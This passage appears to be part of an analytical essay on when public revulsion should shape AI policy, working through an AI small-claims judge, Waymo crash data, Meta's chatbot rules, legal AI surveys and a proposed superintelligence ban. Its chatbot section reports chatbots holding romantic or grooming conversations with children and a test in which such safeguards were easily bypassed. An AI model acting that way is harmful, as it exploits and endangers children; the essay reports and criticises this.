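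Only some strong convictions deserve that position. A constraint has a good claim to override a favourable estimate if an identifiable person could complain of being wronged and the gains to others wouldn't justify the wrong. The claimant whose messages the program reads has such a complaint. So does someone who asks for a person to hear the case about her home but whom the court forces to accept a machine's verdict. A claimant who freely chooses the program over a long wait has no such complaint. The conviction that no machine may ever judge a person is therefore a weak basis for a ban, but a much stronger basis for demanding a human alternative.

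People who hold the principle should also be willing to follow it when doing so is to their disadvantage. Someone who says that only a human may penalise another human should have a view on speed cameras that issue automatic fines. If she accepts the cameras, she may be able to name a relevant difference, such as how much judgement the decision requires. If she can't, the court has a reason to doubt that her objection rests on this principle.

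Robert Nozick, the American philosopher who made such "side constraints" famous in 1974, left open whether they hold even when breaking them would prevent a catastrophe. Many philosophers think breaking one can be justified if others would otherwise lose enough, although nobody has a convincing way to say exactly how much is enough. The court can at least refuse to treat convenience as an emergency. It might suspend the right to a human hearing for a few months if a flood left it with no judges and thousands of families waiting for repairs, but it shouldn't suspend that right just because the program is 20% cheaper.

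### What a repelled majority may forbid

A majority may also want to forbid something that wrongs nobody. In 1959 the English judge Patrick Devlin argued that the law could punish private immorality if ordinary people felt genuine disgust at it, because a society needs a shared morality to survive. He was answering an official committee that had recommended legalising private homosexual acts between men. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that Devlin had no evidence that tolerating such acts would make society fall apart. Society did not fall apart after Parliament legalised them in England and Wales in 1967.

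Adding up people's feelings can support the same conclusion as Devlin's argument. Suppose a million people each feel one unit of distress about chatbots that imitate the dead, while 500 bereaved parents would each gain 1,000 units of comfort from one. The distress adds up to a million units and the comfort to 500,000, so a government that only counted feelings would ban the chatbots. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to this kind of sum in 1977. He distinguished what people want for themselves from what they want for others, which he called *external preferences*. Counting external preferences can make one person's freedom depend on how much others approve of her life. Excluding them would remove the million units of distress from the sum.

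The distinction gives a different result for the small-claims program, because the claimants who object to it are the people it would judge. Their preference is about their own lives and should count in full. Similarly, illustrators who object to AI training are objecting to the use of their own work, and a right to use a technology doesn't include a right to take other people's work for it.

Some objections combine disapproval of other people's choices with a personal complaint. A parent may only disapprove of other families having chatbots that imitate their dead children, but if she comes under pressure to have one herself, she also has a complaint on her own behalf. A regulator can address that pressure, for instance by banning advertisements aimed at the recently bereaved, while still letting parents who want a chatbot have one.

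In 1985, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a practical way to limit the weight given to offence. He thought offence counted for more when it was intense, widespread and hard to avoid. The regulator should then weigh it against how much the activity matters to those who do it and whether they could do it at another time or place. This could justify keeping a realistic simulation of a dead person off a public billboard, but it gives very little support to banning conversations with one in someone's own bedroom, where nobody else has to see or hear them.

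### Trying the program and being able to stop

The court has options besides allowing the program everywhere and forbidding it for good. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the program is worse than the judges. Allowing a bad program would cause 100 units of harm, and rejecting a good one would cause 40. The expected harm is 30 units for approval and 28 for rejection, so rejection is only slightly better.

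Suppose the court tries the program on a tenth of its cases for a year. A bad program would do 10 units of harm in that time, and delaying a good one would do 8. The expected harm from the trial is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 8, or 8.6 units. If the trial leads to the wrong final decision one time in ten, that adds 5.8 units, for a total of 14.4, about half the expected harm of either decision today.

The saving depends on the court being able to stop using the program. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. People can easily change a technology early on, when they don't yet know its effects, but by the time they know them, it is hard to change. A court that dismisses its judges at the start of a trial of the program loses most of its ability to go back. A court should therefore keep its judges during the trial, sign a contract it can end without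 a large penalty, and promise to reopen any case the program got wrong.

The court should also set the stopping rule in advance. For example, independent judges could review 1,000 verdicts, and the court would end the trial if more than 50 were wrong. A program with a true error rate of 7% would have less than a 1% chance of passing, and one at 3% would almost never fail. A program at 5.5% could easily pass, so the court needs a larger trial if that difference matters.

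A trial can't address some doubts. A one-year trial is too short to reveal harm that builds up over decades, and a company that publishes a model's full code and parameters can't recall the copies. A small scale also doesn't excuse breaking a moral constraint, since secretly reading 50 people's messages wrongs all 50 of them. Using volunteers resolves an objection about consent, provided that people who refuse aren't put at the back of a two-year queue.

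When the court surveys volunteers before and after their cases, it should include those who dropped out. If volunteers' revulsion fades, the program may have responded to what they said better than they expected, or they may simply have got used to it. Asking them why their reaction changed would help the court tell which, especially if it compares the answers of people who won with those of people who lost.

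## Four AI decisions worked through

Of the four decisions, the one about driverless taxis is the easiest to judge. The taxis have already had a trial much like the one the small-claims court should run, with volunteer passengers and years of results. The other three decisions concern chatbots that hold romantic conversations with children, AI that decides court cases, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at almost all mental work.

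### Driverless cars

*5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. Of these, 71% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 5% had ridden in one. Among those riders, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else. Adventurous people are more likely to try a driverless car, so experience probably explains only part of that difference. These figures are about people's own comfort, and someone who would never ride in a driverless car might still let her neighbours use one.

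People set a high standard for driverless cars, partly because they overrate their own driving. According to Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the median American driver in one survey thought she was in the top quarter of drivers. She also thought that two-thirds of crashes would disappear if everyone drove as she did, so a driverless car would have to crash 67% less often than average to match how well she thinks she drives. People also judge a crash as more severe and less acceptable when a driverless car causes it than when a human causes a comparable one.

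The newest crash figures meet even that standard. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has published results for 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas up to June 2026. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's percentages.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
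| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The 95% is imprecise because it is based on only three crashes. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The evidence on deaths alone is even weaker, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

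The comparison group is all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. A parent deciding whether to send her daughter home by robotaxi may care more about how it compares with a sober driver. If sober, attentive drivers had half as many serious crashes as the average driver, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer than those sober, attentive drivers.

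The injury figure also depends on an assumption that human drivers do not report 32% of their injury crashes to the police. Without adjusting for this, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, but the crash counts come from reports that federal law requires, anyone can download the data, and its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. A supplier that meets those conditions has answered much of the worry about a company evaluating its own product. Waymo is less careful in its publicity. In a September post, it called the evidence "unequivocal" and said that at least 841 people avoided injury, though 841 is an estimate of crashes that didn't happen.

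The bigger limitation is where the cars drove. Quartz (2026), reporting on an earlier version of the data, notes analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, where California's regulator has found a problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways starting 11 November 2026, after three of its cars drove into an active construction zone near Burlingame despite corrections the company had made after similar incidents in May.

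According to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions. This is a weak defence, because a car that enters a closed lane at night may meet no one the first ten times and a road crew the eleventh. The ban inconveniences passengers fairly little, since they can still travel by other streets, and a regulator needs only a modest chance of serious harm to justify such a minor restriction. Waymo itself temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

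School buses raise a similar concern. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes a federal inquiry, opened on 6 November, into whether a software update stopped Waymo's cars from passing buses that were letting children off. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Again there were no reported collisions. But thousands of cars run the same software, so they can all make the same mistake on the same morning, and the fault would show up in average crash rates only after it had hurt someone.

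Some objections are not about crashes. In Minneapolis, a proposal would put a paid human "safety monitor" in every driverless taxi (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). The council passed an ordinance requiring a person in each car, the mayor vetoed it, and on 15 October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, 2026, *Driverless rideshares*). The ordinance's supporters plan to try again. In Washington, D.C., a revised bill would limit each operator to 200 vehicles and give rideshare drivers the right to bargain collectively (Rogers, 2026, *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*). In San Diego, transport officials want more local control over where the cars may go (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*).

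A driver who could lose her job has a real complaint, and a 95% reduction in serious crashes doesn't address it. But if a council requires a safety monitor for that reason, it should defend the requirement as a way to protect jobs and ask whether it is a good one. There is little evidence that a monitor makes ordinary streets safer. The role could also be unfair to the person doing it, because Bonnefon and colleagues report that when a human and a machine both fail to prevent a crash, people usually blame the human more.

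On surface streets in the cities studied, public unease should count for very little as evidence of danger. On freeways and around school buses, regulators can act on specific failures without relying on that unease. The conclusion about surface streets would change if independent researchers recalculated the results and found a much smaller reduction, or if a shared software fault caused about 55 more serious crashes over the same distance, enough to eliminate the whole advantage. The conclusion about freeways would change if Waymo drove through many closed test roads without error and then published a freeway comparison as detailed as its present one.

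### Chatbots that flirt with children

In August 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. It set out what chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the products. The rules allowed a chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

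Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company confirmed that the document was genuine, but said the passages were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Politicians from both major American parties reacted immediately. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation within a day, and Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called the rules "disgusting and evil". Later that month, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and other AI companies in a letter that they would answer for harming children.

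This revulsion passes the tests for a reaction better than almost any other in AI. People can say at once what is wrong. An adult who spoke to a child this way would be grooming them, and parents have long experience of that danger. The objection doesn't depend on who the child is or on the machine seeming eerie, since the same words on a plain screen would be just as bad. Unlike a human abuser, a chatbot has no desires of its own and can't meet the child afterwards. But a child can still learn from it that secrecy and flattery from an older admirer are normal, and the company can still profit from the time she spends talking to it.

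The expert assessment here is unusually weak. The document set rules for labelling answers, and the parts Reuters published did not estimate how many children would have such conversations or what would happen to them. In Meta's defence, the document stated that its standards didn't necessarily describe ideal or even preferable answers, and any rules for borderline cases have to draw a line somewhere. But approval by a chief ethicist shows only that someone with that title agreed, and it can't replace evidence from people who treat abused children.

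Some of Meta's own child-safety staff seem to have objected to romantic chatbots involving minors, according to internal messages that Reuters reported on in January 2026. The messages came from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, and Meta said the state had chosen them selectively. If they are representative, Meta's child-safety experts agreed more with the public than with the company's approved rules.

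Evidence on harm has grown since, but most of it measures exposure. In September 2025, two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, published a test of Character.AI, a rival service. Adults posing as children talked to its chatbots for 50 hours and recorded 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes. The largest category was grooming and sexual exploitation, with 296. The testers were looking for harmful responses, so an ordinary child would probably encounter fewer, but the test shows that the safeguards were easy to get past.

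In October 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, reported that 19% of high school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. The share who have had one themselves could be lower, because if one student tells ten friends about a relationship with a chatbot, all eleven can truthfully say yes.

The most serious evidence comes from individual cases. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intense and sometimes sexual conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle. One death can't show how often such conversations cause serious harm, and the settlement doesn't establish that they caused his death. Better evidence will come slowly because researchers can't ethically run an experiment that assigns some children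 to use a flirtatious chatbot.

A regulator doesn't have to wait for it. How likely harm must be to justify a restriction depends on what people would lose, and a child loses almost nothing if a chatbot won't play her boyfriend. If wrongly allowing these conversations would be 99 times as bad as wrongly forbidding them, a chance of harm above 1% is enough to justify forbidding them. The revulsion hardly needs to change the estimate here, because any reasonable estimate is already above that threshold.

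Broader rules have more drawbacks. A badly made filter could stop a 15-year-old from asking how to turn someone down kindly or getting help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. In October 2025, Hawley and other senators proposed banning all companion chatbots for minors. Such a ban would also affect children who use them to practise conversation, and enforcing it could require adults to prove their age. The anger at Meta's rules strongly supports stopping romantic role-play with children, but it gives much weaker support to this wider ban, which needs its own evidence.

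Meta said in late August 2025 that it was training its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers, and in January 2026 it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. California passed a law requiring companies to take steps to stop companion chatbots from showing known minors sexually explicit images or telling them to take part in sexual conduct.

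It is hard to think of evidence that would make romantic role-play with young children acceptable. Even a study that found no lasting harm would leave the objection that a company was exploiting someone too young to consent. Evidence could much more easily change the verdict on companion chatbots in general. If a good trial found that a non-romantic companion left lonely teenagers less lonely after six months without reducing the time they spent with friends, the case for a complete ban would be much weaker.

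### AI that decides court cases

The German comparison of experts and the public found that they disagreed about AI that decides legal cases, but its one-line scenario couldn't show why. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* comes closer to explaining the disagreement. In June 2025, 488 Germans read a story about a tenant and a landlord who each ask an AI for legal advice, fail to agree, and go to court, where another AI system settles the dispute without a human judge. Participants described the risks and benefits in their own words, then said whether the benefits outweighed the risks.

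Mistakes by the AI were by far the most common worry about this machine mediator. The lack of a human element, such as empathy or understanding of the people involved, came second. For legal advice, worries about the AI's data and knowledge of the law came second, and the lack of a human element came third. So people care more about having a human involved when they are settling a case than when they are looking up their rights.

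On average, participants leaned slightly towards the benefits, at 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. That seems much more favourable than the American rating of an AI judge for small claims, which was well below neutral, but the stakes and wording differ. The German story involved a rent dispute and left open whether the AI's solution was binding. One participant thought AI could help people settle out of court but that a judge must decide once a case goes to court.

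The survey didn't test how much of the objection would disappear if the program became more accurate, but its results allow a rough guess. On average, participants rated AI recommendations 2.92 out of 5 for being fair, trustworthy and unbiased. Each extra point was associated with a 0.31-point higher verdict on the mediator. If everyone gave AI a 5, the average verdict would rise by about 0.65, to 3.9. That would be a clear improvement, but still about a point short of complete agreement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

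This guess probably overstates the effect of accuracy. It assumes that trust causes acceptance, but people who like the idea of AI may rate it highly on everything. A perfect score would also require people to believe that the program was unbiased, which a low error rate doesn't prove. Removing all perceived risk from the American equation for acceptability gave a similar result, leaving the AI judge just short of neutral.

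A program may also need to do much better than judges before people call it accurate. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a survey in which Germans thought human experts were wrong 20% to 30% of the time when they predicted who would reoffend. The same people wanted a machine to be wrong less than 10% of the time, which is less than half as often. By that standard, if judges get 5 small-claims cases in 100 wrong, a program that gets 3 wrong would fail, because it would need an error rate below 2.5 in 100.

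Who suffers from the mistakes also matters. Suppose judges make 500 mistakes in 10,000 rent cases, half of them against tenants and half against landlords. The program makes 300, but 250 of those are against tenants, so only landlords are better off. A court that reported only the fall from 5% to 3% would hide this. In research on bail, people preferred algorithms that wrongly flagged different groups at equal rates over algorithms that were equally accurate for each group.

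In the German survey, neither people's experience of discrimination nor their opinion of the legal system had a detectable effect on their verdict on the program. Yet Bonnefon and colleagues cite several studies in which groups at risk of biased human decisions were the least opposed to machines. Perhaps a rent dispute doesn't make people think of discrimination the way a hiring decision would. A court shouldn't assume it knows whether minorities want the program.

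Expert assessment is more fundamentally difficult here than with cars, because lawyers often disagree about whether a verdict is right, while nobody disputes whether a crash happened. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave an AI model an invented war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 American federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of whether the defendant was sympathetic, whereas the judges had tended to be influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Whether this counts as a success for the AI depends on whether one thinks a judge should strictly apply the rules or leave room for mercy.

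*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* concludes that technical improvements can't remove many concerns, and that for now courts and companies should offer AI alongside existing services instead of replacing them. That is sensible, because good test results should reduce the weight given to worries about errors, but not to the wish for a human judge. A court can meet that wish by letting either side insist on one.

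Institutions have mostly moved in this direction. The European Union's AI Act treats AI that helps judges or settles disputes outside court as high-risk and subjects it to special checks. Its preamble says that final decisions must remain a human activity. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association, which settles disputes privately, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction cases argued only in writing. Both sides must agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews its decision. Construction firms with lawyers can consent much more freely than a tenant facing a two-year wait for a judge.

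The most informative evidence would come from people who lose their cases. Suppose a court let claimants choose the program, and those who lost felt as fairly treated as claimants who lost before a judge. The lack of a human judge would then seem to matter less than people expect, and the court could reasonably make the program the normal first step. If those who lost felt that nobody had listened, even when the verdict was right, the court should use the program only to prepare cases for a judge, regardless of whether it made fewer errors.

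### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Early signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

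Because the word "and" joins the two conditions, public enthusiasm could not lift the ban while scientists thought superintelligence unsafe. Public support is an additional requirement, so a mistaken public could only delay a safe technology. This removes the usual worry that laypeople will overrule experts on a question of fact.

Some objectors expect a catastrophe, some don't want machines to surpass humans even if it is safe, and some think a few companies have no right to take the risk for everyone. Gut feelings about superintelligence are poor evidence of whether it would cause a catastrophe, since nobody has experience of anything like it. The audience at Harvard also showed how far one evening can move people's estimates. Expert forecasts deserve more weight, but they have no track record to check and range from a few per cent to much higher.

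Poll results depend heavily on the wording of the questions. The Future of Life Institute commissioned a survey of 2,000 US adults for the statement's launch. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The 64% includes both people who oppose ever developing it and people who want proof of safety first. The second group endorsed the statement's scientific condition, but their answer doesn't show whether they support the public one. Few people would oppose waiting until AI is "proven safe", and the question didn't mention what they might lose by waiting.

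In 2023, the AI Policy Institute, which also favours strict regulation, asked American voters more bluntly whether regulation should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence; 63% said it should and 16% disagreed. The similar figures suggest that the support isn't just a product of one questionnaire. But both sponsors wanted this result, and neither question mentioned what prevention would mean giving up. The Australian survey did describe the benefits at stake, and half of the respondents refused even a 1% risk of catastrophe.

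In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress, and it had not become law by early December. As Reason magazine described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argued that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Whether or not Reason is right, a poll about superintelligence can't show that people support a ban on its precursors, which might include tools they use at work.

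A rough calculation gives the longest delay to superintelligence that would still save more lives than it lost. In the experts' forecasts of major harm, the median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by 2100 was 10% if progress is rapid, which is about 80 million expected deaths. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. If waiting removed the whole risk, the limit would be about 13 years. It would be about 7 years if waiting only halved the risk, and under 3 years if waiting removed the whole risk but that risk was only 2%. All of these inputs are guesses, and someone who also counts the loss of future generations would accept a much longer delay. But on this calculation, a pause of a few years is easier to justify than an indefinite one.

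The best argument for the public condition is consent, because nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. A person who fears driverless cars can at least avoid riding in them, though she may still be hit by one. Without the public condition, companies that expect to profit would decide whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1% chance of such a catastrophe. The decision may also be irreversible, so waiting for agreement keeps more options open than going ahead.

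Something similar has worked on a smaller scale. Finland's nuclear law allows a waste repository only if the safety regulator finds no reason against it and the local council agrees. The council of Eurajoki, a small municipality that already had reactors, voted in favour by 20 to 7 in 2000, and the national parliament approved the project the next year. Residents probably found it easier to agree because they knew they could refuse.

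But in Eurajoki everyone knew whose agreement was necessary. The statement on superintelligence doesn't say whether "strong public buy-in" means 51% or 80%, or whether it includes people outside the countries that build AI. A government that wanted to keep the ban could always cite a poll showing weak support. A company with billions to spend could try to raise support through advertising, and a persuasive AI system could make that easier.

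Familiarity can't help people decide either. Passengers who have tried driverless cars are much more comfortable with them, and supporters of IVF could point to a healthy baby, but nobody can try superintelligence before someone builds it. The public might therefore withhold its support long after the danger had passed, and people with incurable diseases would die because of that delay. A ban in one country may also just move the work to another with weaker safeguards.

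These are better reasons to make the condition precise than to drop it. A scientific panel could report, a citizens' assembly could examine the report, and a legislature could then vote on whether to lift the ban. The legislature could also be required to vote again every two or three years, so that keeping the ban would need continuing support too. This would give the public a real say without turning a poll into law. Most of the world's people would still have no say, and only an international agreement could begin to correct that.

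Several findings would change this verdict. If researchers could reliably predict how a new model would behave when it had far more power than in its tests, and independent teams could not make those methods fail, the scientific condition would be nearly met and a long public veto would be much harder to defend. If a ban pushed development into secret laboratories, it could raise the risk it was meant to reduce. And if most people still supported the ban after hearing that it might delay treatments for their own families by ten years, legislators would have far better evidence of the public's will than any current poll provides.
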